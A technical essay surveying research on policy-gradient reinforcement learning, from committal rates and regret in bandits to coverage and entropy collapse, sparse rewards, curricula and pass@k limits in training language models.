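Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned committal behaviour into a number. Imagine that the learner samples the same action $a$ at every step, and let $\pi_t(a)$ be its probability after $t$ updates. The committal rate is the fastest power of $1/t$ at which the probability of doing anything else disappears:

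$$\kappa(a)=\sup\Big\{c\ge0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{c}\,\big[1-\pi_t(a)\big]<\infty\Big\}$$

They prove that an on-policy algorithm can be certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. The probability of sampling $a$ forever is the product of $\pi_t(a)$ over all $t$. If $1-\pi_t(a)=1/(t+1)$, the rate is 1 and the product is zero, so the learner is certain to try something else eventually. If $1-\pi_t(a)=1/(t+1)^2$, the rate is 2 and the product is one half, so half of all runs would never sample anything else.

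Mei and colleagues assume that all rewards are positive and that the basic algorithms use no baseline, so every sample makes its action more likely. Under natural policy gradient, each sample of $a$ raises its logit by at least a fixed amount. The probability of choosing any other action then falls exponentially, so the committal rate is infinite. Under the ordinary softmax policy gradient, the step contains the factor $1-\pi_t(a)$ and shrinks as the policy commits, so the rate is exactly 1.

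A low committal rate doesn't guarantee success. An algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing. With a baseline above the best reward, natural policy gradient lowers the probability of whichever action it samples, so it also has a rate of zero and never settles on one action.

With exact gradients, natural policy gradient converges exponentially fast, while the gap between the ordinary method's reward and the best possible one shrinks only as $1/t$. Mei and colleagues proved that with sampled gradients, an algorithm that is certain to find the best action can't converge faster than $1/t$, so one that can converge faster must sometimes fail. The proof assumes that the algorithm commits to the best action at the same rate as to at least one worse action, and that sampling the best action every time makes it at least as likely as any other sequence of samples would. The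 baseline between the two best rewards avoids this trade-off between speed and certainty because it commits quickly to the best action and not at all to the others.

Mei and colleagues suggest that this is why practical algorithms perform so differently with different random seeds. TRPO and PPO are closely related to natural policy gradient, so on this account what makes them fast also makes some runs fail. If so, it makes sense to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. For example, if each run independently fails with probability 0.22, the chance that three runs all fail is only about 1 per cent.

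### Certain convergence and high regret

Recent results on the ordinary softmax policy gradient seem to contradict each other. Mei, Dai, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Small steps no more*, prove that in a bandit this method converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate (step size) $\eta$, however large. Rewards can be noisy but must be bounded, and no two actions may have the same mean reward.

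The first part of the proof shows that the learner can't end up sampling only one action. Suppose that after some point it did. The other actions' probabilities would then have a finite sum over all future steps, because otherwise the learner would keep sampling them. Each future change to any logit is at most a constant times one of these probabilities or their total, so all the logits would stay bounded. But bounded logits keep every action's probability above some positive minimum, so the learner would sample every action infinitely often, which is a contradiction. The rest of the proof shows that the learner can't keep switching among worse actions and forget the best one.

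Other work measures regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. A good bandit algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps $n$. If the learner remains stuck on a worse action, its regret grows in proportion to $n$. Lattimore (2026) reports in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* that Baudry and colleagues (2025) found that, with two actions, regret is logarithmic if the learning rate is below the gap $\Delta$ between their mean rewards, but not always if it is above $\Delta$.

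Adding arms can require a much smaller learning rate. Lattimore analyses a continuous-time approximation of a bandit with two good arms, whose mean rewards differ by a small gap $\Delta$, and several much worse arms. At first, both good arms gain probability because they are better than average. The one with the higher probability gains faster because the policy samples it more often, so a lead that arose by chance grows just like one that reflects a better reward.

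In the early phase, the difference between the two logits has a mean of roughly $2(e^{s/2}-1)\Delta$ and a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{\eta\,(e^s-1)}$, where $s$ is training time on a rescaled clock. Both grow at about the same rate, so the noise dominates if $\sqrt\eta$ is much larger than $\Delta$. The policy then favors one of the two arms almost at random. By the time the probability of the bad arms is negligible, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the favored arm, and if that is the wrong one, it is unlikely to recover within the $n$ steps. Avoiding this requires a learning rate of order $\Delta^2$. For a gap of 0.01, the rate must be of order 0.0001, compared with 0.01 when there are only two arms.

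Both results can be true because convergence describes what happens eventually, while regret is the total the learner loses along the way. Suppose the probability that a run is still stuck after $t$ steps is $1/\sqrt t$. Every run escapes eventually, but on average a run spends about 2,000 of its first million steps stuck, far more than the logarithm of a million, which is about 14. Jia and Ouyang (2026) likewise explain in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* that rare runs can make the expected regret large even though every run converges.

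The simulations in *Small steps no more* show that approaching the best arm can take more than a million steps. They used four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, $-0.1$ and $-0.4$, with ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, every run approached the best arm quickly. At the end of training, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 was still far from the best arm, as were three of the ten at 1,000. The runs that did find the best arm converged faster at the higher rates.

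A single early sample can cause such a failure. All four logits start at zero, so the policy has a one in four chance of pulling the second-best arm first. If that pull gives a reward of 0.05 and the learning rate is 1,000, the arm's logit rises to 37.5 and the others fall to $-12.5$. Each of the other arms then has a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$. The policy will eventually try another arm, but on average this takes more than $10^{21}$ steps.

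Guarantees of low regret do exist for small learning rates. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves for ordinary discrete steps that with $k$ arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and

$$\eta\le\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nk)}$$

the expected regret is at most of order $k\log(k)\log(n)/\eta$. Here $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest gaps between the best arm and a worse one. With ten arms, gaps from 0.1 to 0.5 and a million steps, the learning rate has to be about 0.00001. The expression for the regret then comes to about 30 million, which is more than the learner could possibly lose in a million steps. The guarantee becomes useful only for much longer runs.

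Jia and Ouyang allow larger learning rates, roughly the smallest gap divided by the number of arms if the noise has unit variance. Their bound is also logarithmic in $n$, but it includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of arms. With ten arms and gaps from 0.01 to 1, this constant exceeds $10^{16}$. Their result is compatible with Lattimore's example because the number of arms there grows with the logarithm of $n$, so the constant can exceed $n$. For any fixed bandit, the logarithmic growth still matters more than the constant once $n$ is large enough.

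### Beyond bandits

The convergence and regret theorems for the ordinary policy gradient in *Small steps no more*, both of Lattimore's papers and Jia and Ouyang's all concern bandits with a separate logit for each action. The failures are easier to extend to larger problems than these guarantees are. A bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state, so an algorithm that can fail on a bandit has no general guarantee for larger problems. This doesn't show how often the algorithm fails in tasks that people care about.

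Chung and colleagues tested longer tasks in a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The agent started in one room. The two neighbouring rooms contained goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room contained a goal worth 1. They calculated the exact value of every action, so the only noise came from which states and actions the agent sampled. As in the bandits, lower baselines made the policy commit sooner and get stuck more often. With 1 subtracted from the minimum-variance baseline, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines gave better returns, but the policy stayed more random and didn't fully converge to the best route.

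This experiment used no neural network, and the idea that committal behaviour matters as much in deep reinforcement learning is still a conjecture. Differences between random seeds are weak evidence for it, because a seed also determines a network's initial weights. PPO also differs from the algorithms in the theorems because it limits its updates and usually uses a learned value baseline. Mei and colleagues leave open the effects of such limits and of regularisation, and their theory assumes rewards without noise. To isolate the effect in a deep network, one could add a constant to its minimum-variance baseline in some runs and subtract it in others, as Chung and colleagues did in the grid, and check whether the runs with the lower baseline get stuck more often.

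## How good answers disappear while reward rises

The bandits in the last section got stuck because of unlucky samples. But a policy can lose its best answers even when every gradient is exact and its expected reward is rising. Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE and call it coverage collapse.

Coverage describes how readily a policy produces optimal responses. If $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of highest-reward responses to a problem $x$, then

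$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x\,|\,x)}\right]$$

$C_\pi$ is the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response, averaged over problems, so lower is better. A single hard problem can dominate the average. If a model succeeds half the time on one problem and once in a thousand attempts on another, its $C_\pi$ over the two is 501.

Good coverage makes a model useful even without training. If we draw $N$ responses and keep the one with the highest reward, the chance that none of them is optimal is at most $C_\pi/N$. But good coverage doesn't guarantee that the model is easy to train. Huang and colleagues construct a bandit whose base model needs only six samples per optimal response, and show that REINFORCE can reach near-optimal reward only by passing through policies that need exponentially many samples.

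### The runner-up takes over

Suppose the base model gives the best answer, with reward 1, a probability of 1/6. A runner-up with reward 0.95 has probability 1/3, and the remaining half is spread over many wrong answers with reward 0. The average reward is 0.483. Each logit's gradient is the answer's probability times its reward above the average:

$$\tfrac16(1-0.483)=0.086\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac13(0.95-0.483)=0.156$$

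Both answers are far above average, but the runner-up's logit rises nearly twice as fast because the policy chooses it twice as often.

The best answer's probability also rises at first, to about 0.17, because the wrong answers become less likely. But raising one logit in a softmax lowers every other probability by the same factor, so the runner-up's growth soon reduces the best answer's probability faster than the best answer's own gains raise it. The table uses exact gradients with a step size of 0.2 and assumes there are so many wrong answers that each one's logit barely moves.

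| Updates | Best answer | Runner-up | Wrong answers | Expected reward | Samples per best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.48 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.073 | 0.826 | 0.101 | 0.86 | 14 |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.94 | 85 |

The expected reward has nearly doubled, while the best answer has become 14 times rarer.

### Why the loss is exponential

Let $p$, $q$ and $b$ be the probabilities of the best answer, the runner-up and all the wrong answers together, and let $\delta$ be the reward gap between the best answer and the runner-up. With the wrong answers' logits held still or not, subtracting one logit gradient from the other shows that $\log(p/q)$ changes at the rate

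$$b\,(p-q)+\delta\,q\,(b+2p)$$

The $b(p-q)$ term favours whichever of the two answers is already more common. The $\delta$ term always favours the best answer, but it is small when the gap is small. Once the runner-up has nearly all the probability, the best answer starts to catch up only when $b$ falls to about $2\delta p$, which is a tenth of $p$ in this example.

After 500 updates, $b$ is still slightly larger than $p$. As the runner-up grows, the best answer and the wrong answers shrink by nearly the same factor, so $p/b$ hardly changes. Each time $b/q$ falls by a factor of $e$, $\log(p/b)$ rises by only about $\delta p/b$. The best answer therefore can't recover until $b/q$ has fallen by a factor of $e$ on the order of $1/\delta$ times, and by then the best answer has become rarer by a factor exponential in $1/\delta$.

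The construction of Huang and colleagues starts from the same probabilities. The runner-up's reward is $1-3\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/64 and is also the permitted shortfall from the best possible reward. About $1/\varepsilon$ wrong answers share the remaining half. (If a single wrong answer held all of it, the gradient would push that answer's logit down directly, and the collapse would be much milder.) For any learning rate up to 1/5, a run that gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and stays there must first pass through a policy with

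$$\tfrac17 e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}<C_\pi\le 3e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$$

Until it gets there, expected reward rises at every step. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps, because the gradient on a rare answer's logit contains that answer's probability. At a learning rate of 0.2, the theorem gives these values:

| Shortfall $\varepsilon$ | Runner-up's reward | Samples per best answer during the collapse | Minimum steps with a KL penalty | Minimum steps without one |
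|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 2 to 37 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 390 to 8,100 | 680 | $4\times10^{25}$ |
| 0.0001 | 0.9997 | $10^{10}$ to $2\times10^{11}$ | $6\times10^{10}$ | about $10^{270}$ |

The bounds are too loose to be informative at a shortfall of 0.01. They are enormous at smaller shortfalls, but a policy that always gives the runner-up then loses very little reward. The theorem therefore matters mainly when someone needs almost the full reward, or when the reward understates how much better the best answer is. Huang and colleagues also tested a milder bandit in which the runner-up's reward was 0.8 and the best answer's initial probability was 1/16. With exact gradients and a KL penalty, REINFORCE still took 7,364 steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99.

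### Why a penalty towards the base model fails

A KL penalty towards the base model looks like an obvious remedy, since the base model has good coverage. With a penalty of weight $1/\eta$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward in this bandit, the best answer must have a probability of at least 2/3, which makes it at least twice as likely as the runner-up. It starts out half as likely, so the penalised optimum must favour it by an extra factor of four. That requires $e^{3\varepsilon\eta}\ge4$, or

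$$\frac1\eta\le\frac{3\varepsilon}{\log 4}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the penalty's weight $\frac1\eta$ can be at most 0.0022. The penalty effectively adds $\frac1\eta\log(\pi_{\text{base}}/\pi)$ to an answer's reward, so if the best answer has become a thousand times rarer than under the base model, it gets a bonus of at most 0.015. The answer's low probability further reduces the bonus's effect on the gradient. The penalty helps a little, since it changes the lower bound on the number of steps from exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ to exponential in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

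A stronger penalty would preserve coverage but prevent most of the improvement. With $\eta=1$ and a reward gap of 0.05, the penalised optimum still produces the best answer only 0.53 times as often as the runner-up.

### Resetting the reference policy

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse keeps the strong penalty but regularly replaces its reference, the base model, with the latest policy. Each round then has a modest goal close to the current policy, and the improvements add up over many rounds. If every round is solved exactly, the policy after $t$ rounds is

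$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{t\eta r(y)}$$

Here an answer's growth depends on its reward, not on how common it is, so the best answer gains on all the others in every round. With $\eta=1$ in the example, the best answer overtakes the runner-up in round 14, and its probability never drops below 1/6. The shortfall in reward after $t$ rounds is at most $\log C_{\text{base}}/(\eta t)$.

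When the policy is a table of logits, this exact update is the natural policy gradient, which works well with exact gradients but can commit to a bad action when it relies on samples. The guarantee for approximate updates therefore has strict conditions. For a base model that needs six samples per optimal response, with $\eta=1$ and a target shortfall of 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, each ending within a KL divergence of about $6\times10^{-9}$ of its exact solution. On at least 80 per cent of problems, the policy then stays at least half as likely as the base model to give an optimal response throughout training.

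Huang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, and the squared-loss method behind the Kimi language models, can meet such a requirement using numbers of samples and gradient steps that grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$. These full guarantees assume that each logit and the reward are linear functions of the same fixed features, whereas training a language model also changes its features. The theory also treats a response as a single action, so it doesn't cover agents that interact with an environment over many turns.

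In the milder bandit, reaching a reward of 0.99 took 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps, and 520 when it was reset every 10. These runs used exact gradients on a table of logits, so they are weak evidence of how much resets help in language models. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, two training recipes for reasoning models, reset the reference periodically. But many recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch, which may be too few to solve a round accurately, and others have no KL penalty. PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive for large changes in probability, might preserve coverage by itself, but nobody has proved that.

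### Fewer ways to be right

This collapse can't happen on a single problem if the reward is always 0 or 1. The expected reward is then the probability of an optimal response, so one can't rise while the other falls. But the variety of correct answers can still disappear.

Suppose the runner-up in the example is also fully correct and gets a reward of 1. The more common answer still gains faster, and no gap $\delta$ now helps the rarer one. By the time the error rate has fallen to 5 per cent, the rarer correct answer's probability has dropped from 17 to 3 per cent. Its method may be the only one that works on some later problem, but the reward on this problem does nothing to preserve it.

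Researchers usually track this narrowing with entropy, $H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is high when a policy spreads its probability widely and zero when it always makes the same choice. For language models, they mostly average entropy over tokens. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy to a very low value during training.

For a small natural-gradient step of size $\eta$, the change in entropy is approximately

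$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),A(y)\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a version of this formula for whole responses. If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.8 and a wrong one otherwise, the covariance is 0.22, and a step of 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.50 to about 0.48. If the correct answer has a probability of only 0.2, the covariance is negative, and entropy rises until the two are equally likely.

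*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for ordinary policy gradients, where each action's contribution is also weighted by its probability, so common actions matter most. Since a capable base model is usually more confident in its correct answers, entropy tends to fall even with fresh samples and exact advantages. Entropy can also collapse under GRPO, even though its advantages average to zero within each group. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base consistently gave higher probabilities to its above-average responses than to its below-average ones.

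Entropy can also explode. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a study of agent training, shows that if the gradients of successful and failed responses point in similar enough directions, penalising the failures can make every sampled response less likely. Probability then moves to responses that nobody has checked. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. Its next two versions had an entropy explosion instead.

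### Preserving and steering entropy

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui et al., 2025) uses the covariance relation to explain why accuracy tends to rise as entropy falls. If a model can gain accuracy only by losing entropy, it will stop improving when it has no entropy left to lose. Li and colleagues accept that standard algorithms show this trade-off, but argue that it can be avoided by choosing which responses contribute to the gradient.

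Cui and colleagues proposed two ways to handle the few tokens that have both a high probability and a high advantage. Clip-Cov removes them from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested Clip-Cov with its original settings, which remove only about two tokens in ten thousand. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a bonus to the advantage of tokens chosen where the model was uncertain. It caps the bonus at a fraction of the original advantage's size, so the bonus can't turn a negative advantage positive.

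PPO's clipping also affects entropy. With a limit of 20 per cent, the objective doesn't reward raising a token's probability from 0.01 to above 0.012 on one batch, however good the token is. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28 per cent but keeps the lower one at 20, so the probability of rare tokens can increase more. Petrenko and colleagues found that a rounding error can have the opposite effect. Common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format, and the rounding makes probability ratios look too large on average, so good tokens reach the upper limit too early and bad ones reach the lower limit too late.

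Correcting such numerical problems was enough for their model to solve 79 per cent of the normal test tasks and 71 per cent of the harder ones in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps, which they report as the best result to date. They also developed REPO, which adjusts advantages to keep entropy near a target, and ADAPO, which adjusts the clipping limits. When training reused older samples, these methods performed best and closed the gap with fully on-policy training. The resulting models also still learned well when training moved to a new environment.

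Li and colleagues control entropy more directly with a method called Entrocraft. When entropy falls below a chosen range, Entrocraft discards the responses with positive advantages, so the model learns only from its worse responses for a few steps. When entropy is too high, it discards the responses with negative advantages. This let them compare entropy schedules, and the best one started high and declined linearly to a slightly lower value. With Entrocraft, a 4-billion-parameter model beat an 8-billion-parameter baseline, and performance kept improving for up to four times as long before levelling off. On AIME-25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts was 50 per cent higher than the baseline's.

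### Useful convergence and premature narrowing

Falling entropy isn't bad in itself. If a problem has one correct answer, the best policy has zero entropy and perfect coverage. High entropy can mean that a model produces many good solutions, or that it spreads its probability over thousands of bad ones. *No Free Lunch* gives an example in which entropy falls without any outside evidence. If a model's reward is its own log-probability for a response, every update makes it more confident, whether or not the response is correct.

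Comparing success rates on one attempt and on many can help distinguish useful convergence from the loss of good answers. Suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, and training produces a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The success rate on a single attempt rises from 10 to 50 per cent. But with 32 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 97 per cent of the problems, while the trained model still solves only 50 per cent. A model that has converged usefully would do better on a single attempt without doing worse over many.

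In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) monitor a research agent for premature narrowing during training. The agent has 9 billion parameters and can use search engines and other tools for 75 turns, and an early choice can determine every later search. They diagnose a collapse when entropy keeps falling and reward has stopped rising. They then resume training from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

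A policy that has finished learning would show the same two signs, so the diagnosis is convincing only if the restarted run reaches a higher reward. In their main run, they restarted from step 20 and report an improving trend in validation scores. But the restart changed both the learning rate and the entropy bonus, and they also increased the number of tool turns during training, so we can't attribute the improvement to entropy alone.

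Much of the other evidence is correlational. Petrenko and colleagues found that checkpoints with more cumulative entropy, summed over training so far, had higher test accuracy. But cumulative entropy grows with every step, and accuracy also rises during a successful run, so the two would be somewhat correlated even if entropy had no effect. Comparisons between runs avoid this problem. Runs whose entropy collapsed early did worse than runs with steady entropy, while entropy differences confined to the last few steps hardly mattered. However, many of these runs used different algorithms, which could have affected both entropy and accuracy.

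Experiments that change entropy deliberately provide stronger evidence, but no method changes only entropy. Entrocraft also changes the balance between successes and failures in the training data, and REPO changes the advantages. The theory of why entropy falls is also uncertain for large models. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the covariance terms during training and found that they correlated only weakly with changes in entropy. It suggests that the optimiser may explain the weak correlation, since the theory assumes plain gradient steps, which practical training doesn't use.

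## Learning only from what is sampled

If a good answer becomes so rare that a model never produces it during training, the model never gets a reward for it. The Berkeley thesis *Learning as a Sampling Problem* argues that many kinds of learning depend on samples in this way. In imitation learning, for example, the agent is given samples of an expert's behaviour and has to learn to produce behaviour with the same distribution.

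The thesis also covers meta-learning, in which an agent learns how to adapt quickly to new tasks. Suppose an agent with parameters $\theta$ produces a rollout $\tau$ in a new task, and learning from it changes the parameters to $\theta'$. The agent then produces another rollout, $\tau'$, with reward $R(\tau')$. Since $\theta$ affects both rollouts, the gradient is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta'}(\tau')\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

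The last term measures how $\theta$ changes the initial rollout, and through it what the agent learns and does next. The thesis argues that meta-learning algorithms have to account for such effects, and that doing so makes agents explore better.

For example, suppose there is a prize behind one of two doors, and a sign shows which one. The agent reads the sign with probability $u$ and then always opens the correct door. Otherwise it guesses. Its expected reward is $(1+u)/2$, so the true gradient with respect to $u$ is $\frac12$. But reading the sign gives no reward by itself, and given whether the agent has read it, the choice of door doesn't depend on $u$. Without the last term, the gradient for $u$ would therefore be zero, and the agent would never learn to read the sign.

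### Batches without a success

The best evidence for the thesis comes from outcome rewards, which depend only on whether the final answer is correct. No update can directly reinforce a success that the model never samples. Since GRPO's update is also zero when all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns from a problem only if its group contains both successes and failures. With a success probability of $p$ and 16 responses, the chance of this is

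$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$$

We can also compare how much information a learner gets from trying a problem and from seeing the answer. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, so one trial's outcome carries on average

$$p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}$$

bits, and the learner can't get more than this from it. Being shown an answer to which the model gave probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits every time.

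| Success probability | Groups of 16 with mixed results | Bits per trial, at most | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 0.29 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 1 | 1 |

At a success probability of 0.01, seeing the answer provides 6.6 bits, about 82 times as much information as one trial provides on average. A successful trial would provide the same 6.6 bits, but only one trial in a hundred succeeds, and a failure provides 0.014 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of supervised learning, because many of the bits in a written solution concern wording that doesn't affect whether it is correct, and it assumes that somebody already knows the answer.

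A fixed baseline would let the model learn something from a group of 16 failures, by making those responses less likely. But if there are millions of possible wrong responses, making 16 of them less likely hardly helps the model find a correct one.

A better algorithm can't always solve this problem. The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* describes an agent that makes $H$ choices between left and right, with a reward at only one of the $2^H$ endpoints. With 20 choices there are about a million endpoints, so even a search that never repeats itself needs about half a million attempts on average, although someone who knows the route can describe it in 20 bits. An agent can do better only if the task has structure, such as partial rewards or a pattern that also appears in easier tasks.

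Groups can also lack successes when there are very few possible answers. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to reason about a group conversation and then decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. On prompts where the model was confidently wrong, all its sampled responses had the same wrong action, so GRPO had nothing to learn from, even though random guesses between the two options would often have been right.

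Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives both decisions equal weight, was 0.536 before reinforcement learning and 0.520 or 0.549 after it, depending on the reward. These differences were no larger than those between random seeds. Supervised training on the model's own correct reasoning didn't help either, because it left out the cases the model got wrong. Training directly on the correct decisions gave a macro-F1 of 0.620, although that model answered without reasoning.

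Missing signals may not explain the whole failure. When Mendi and Bent made the samples more diverse and trained for longer, they estimated that the effective gradient was five to ten times larger, but performance levelled off at the same point.

### When every reward is zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved at first. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph, in which several branches leave a central node, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each. Following one random branch without mistakes would succeed one time in ten, so the complete lack of success suggests that the model couldn't trace the branches reliably.

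They tried four methods:

- Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO scores each step of a response by how much it changes the chance of success, which it estimates by completing the response several times from before and after the step.
- Rewarding Progress does the same, but another policy, called the prover, writes the completions.
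- Best-of-N-aware finetuning trains the model to get at least one of $N$ responses right, which should encourage it to try different approaches.

All four methods worked on a small graph with three branches of three nodes, which the model initially solved about 20 per cent of the time. On the hard graph, every method's success rate stayed at zero, even after Prakash and Buvanesh trained VinePPO and Rewarding Progress for about five times as long as the others.

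VinePPO is supposed to give feedback on every step, but if all completions fail, it estimates a zero chance of success before and after each step. Best-of-N-aware finetuning gave failed responses very large weights, and the model began repeating the same characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented this but didn't produce any successes.

With Rewarding Progress, Prakash and Buvanesh also tried provers that could solve about 65 and 85 per cent of the hard graphs. Roughly half or more of the steps then received a non-zero score, but the model still failed, and its responses often became repetitive. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model for their scores to be useful. If so, feedback on individual steps isn't enough by itself.

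With ordinary Dr. GRPO, the model did eventually learn to solve the hard graphs when half of the training data was easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. Other easy graphs didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer in the list of connections. Training on an equal mix of all four kinds also worked, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance which difficulty will help.

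The 65 per cent prover is even stronger evidence of transfer, because it had trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes. It learned to solve many hard graphs without ever being rewarded for solving one. Training can't reinforce a success the model never samples, but training on other problems can lead the model to start sampling it. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the easier graphs teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and going back to try another.

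As noted earlier, Qu and colleagues slowed progress on a hard mathematics problem by adding an unrelated easy one. Their result is compatible with Prakash and Buvanesh's if easy problems help only when the skills they teach carry over to the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one small model on one kind of puzzle. Their remedy also requires some useful problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

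### Choosing problems the model can learn from

A curriculum controls which problems a model trains on and when. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster and Foerster, 2025) selects problems by their learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's current success rate. Learnability is highest at $p=\frac12$ and zero for problems that the model always or never solves. It is also the factor in the exact gradient for a single correct action, so a model trained with policy gradients learns fastest from the problems this method selects.

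At the start of ordinary training on MATH, a collection of competition problems, the model failed all eight attempts on nearly half of the questions. It might still solve some of them with more attempts, since a model that solves a question 5 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row. Under the curriculum, the model makes eight attempts at each of 256 randomly chosen questions and trains on the 64 with the highest learnability.

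Foster and Foerster tested this with PPO and VinePPO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. In every case, the curriculum reached the same accuracy in about a quarter as many training steps and ended with higher accuracy. With PPO, it generated four times as many responses per step. But updating the model took about ten times as long as generating one ordinary batch, so they estimated that each step took only 1.27 times as long. Training on all the extra responses in larger batches worked about as well, but the updates required four times as much compute.

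Measurements of learnability soon become outdated because the model keeps changing. When Foster and Foerster selected new GSM8K questions only every 50 steps, the model learned to solve nearly 90 per cent of the selected questions, but its accuracy on the others didn't improve. Selecting new questions at every step worked best.

This approach mostly avoids very hard problems. A model that solves a question 1 per cent of the time has only about an 8 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so the curriculum usually skips that question. On MATH, the curriculum began with simpler questions and gradually added harder ones as the model improved. This works for the hardest questions only if progress on other problems eventually makes the model able to solve them some of the time.

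### Can reinforcement learning exceed the base model's reach?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more common, training might be limited to problems the base model can already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ responses is correct.

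Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the original models usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) gradually fell.

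Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, where faulty reasoning can still produce the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems on which its average accuracy was below 5 per cent, and for 24 of them it had written at least one valid derivation. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

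Yue and colleagues also argue that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, a base model solved nearly every problem that its trained version solved. The base model also gave the trained model's responses about the same probability as its own more typical responses, but this comparison is weak evidence because it used only two problems, with 16 responses from each model. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

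Lost entropy explains only part of the decline. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's responses to match the base model's entropy, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of eight also helped only slightly. With eight responses, a problem with a success probability of 0.001 produces a mixed group less than 1 per cent of the time, but at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds 64 per cent of the time. Pass@k at large $k$ can therefore include successes that were almost never sampled during training.

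Calling the base model a strict limit is misleading, because a softmax policy gives every possible response a non-zero probability, so the base model can in principle already write every solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain the right answer. The important questions are which problems a model can solve within a practical number of attempts, and whether training can increase how many it solves within that limit.

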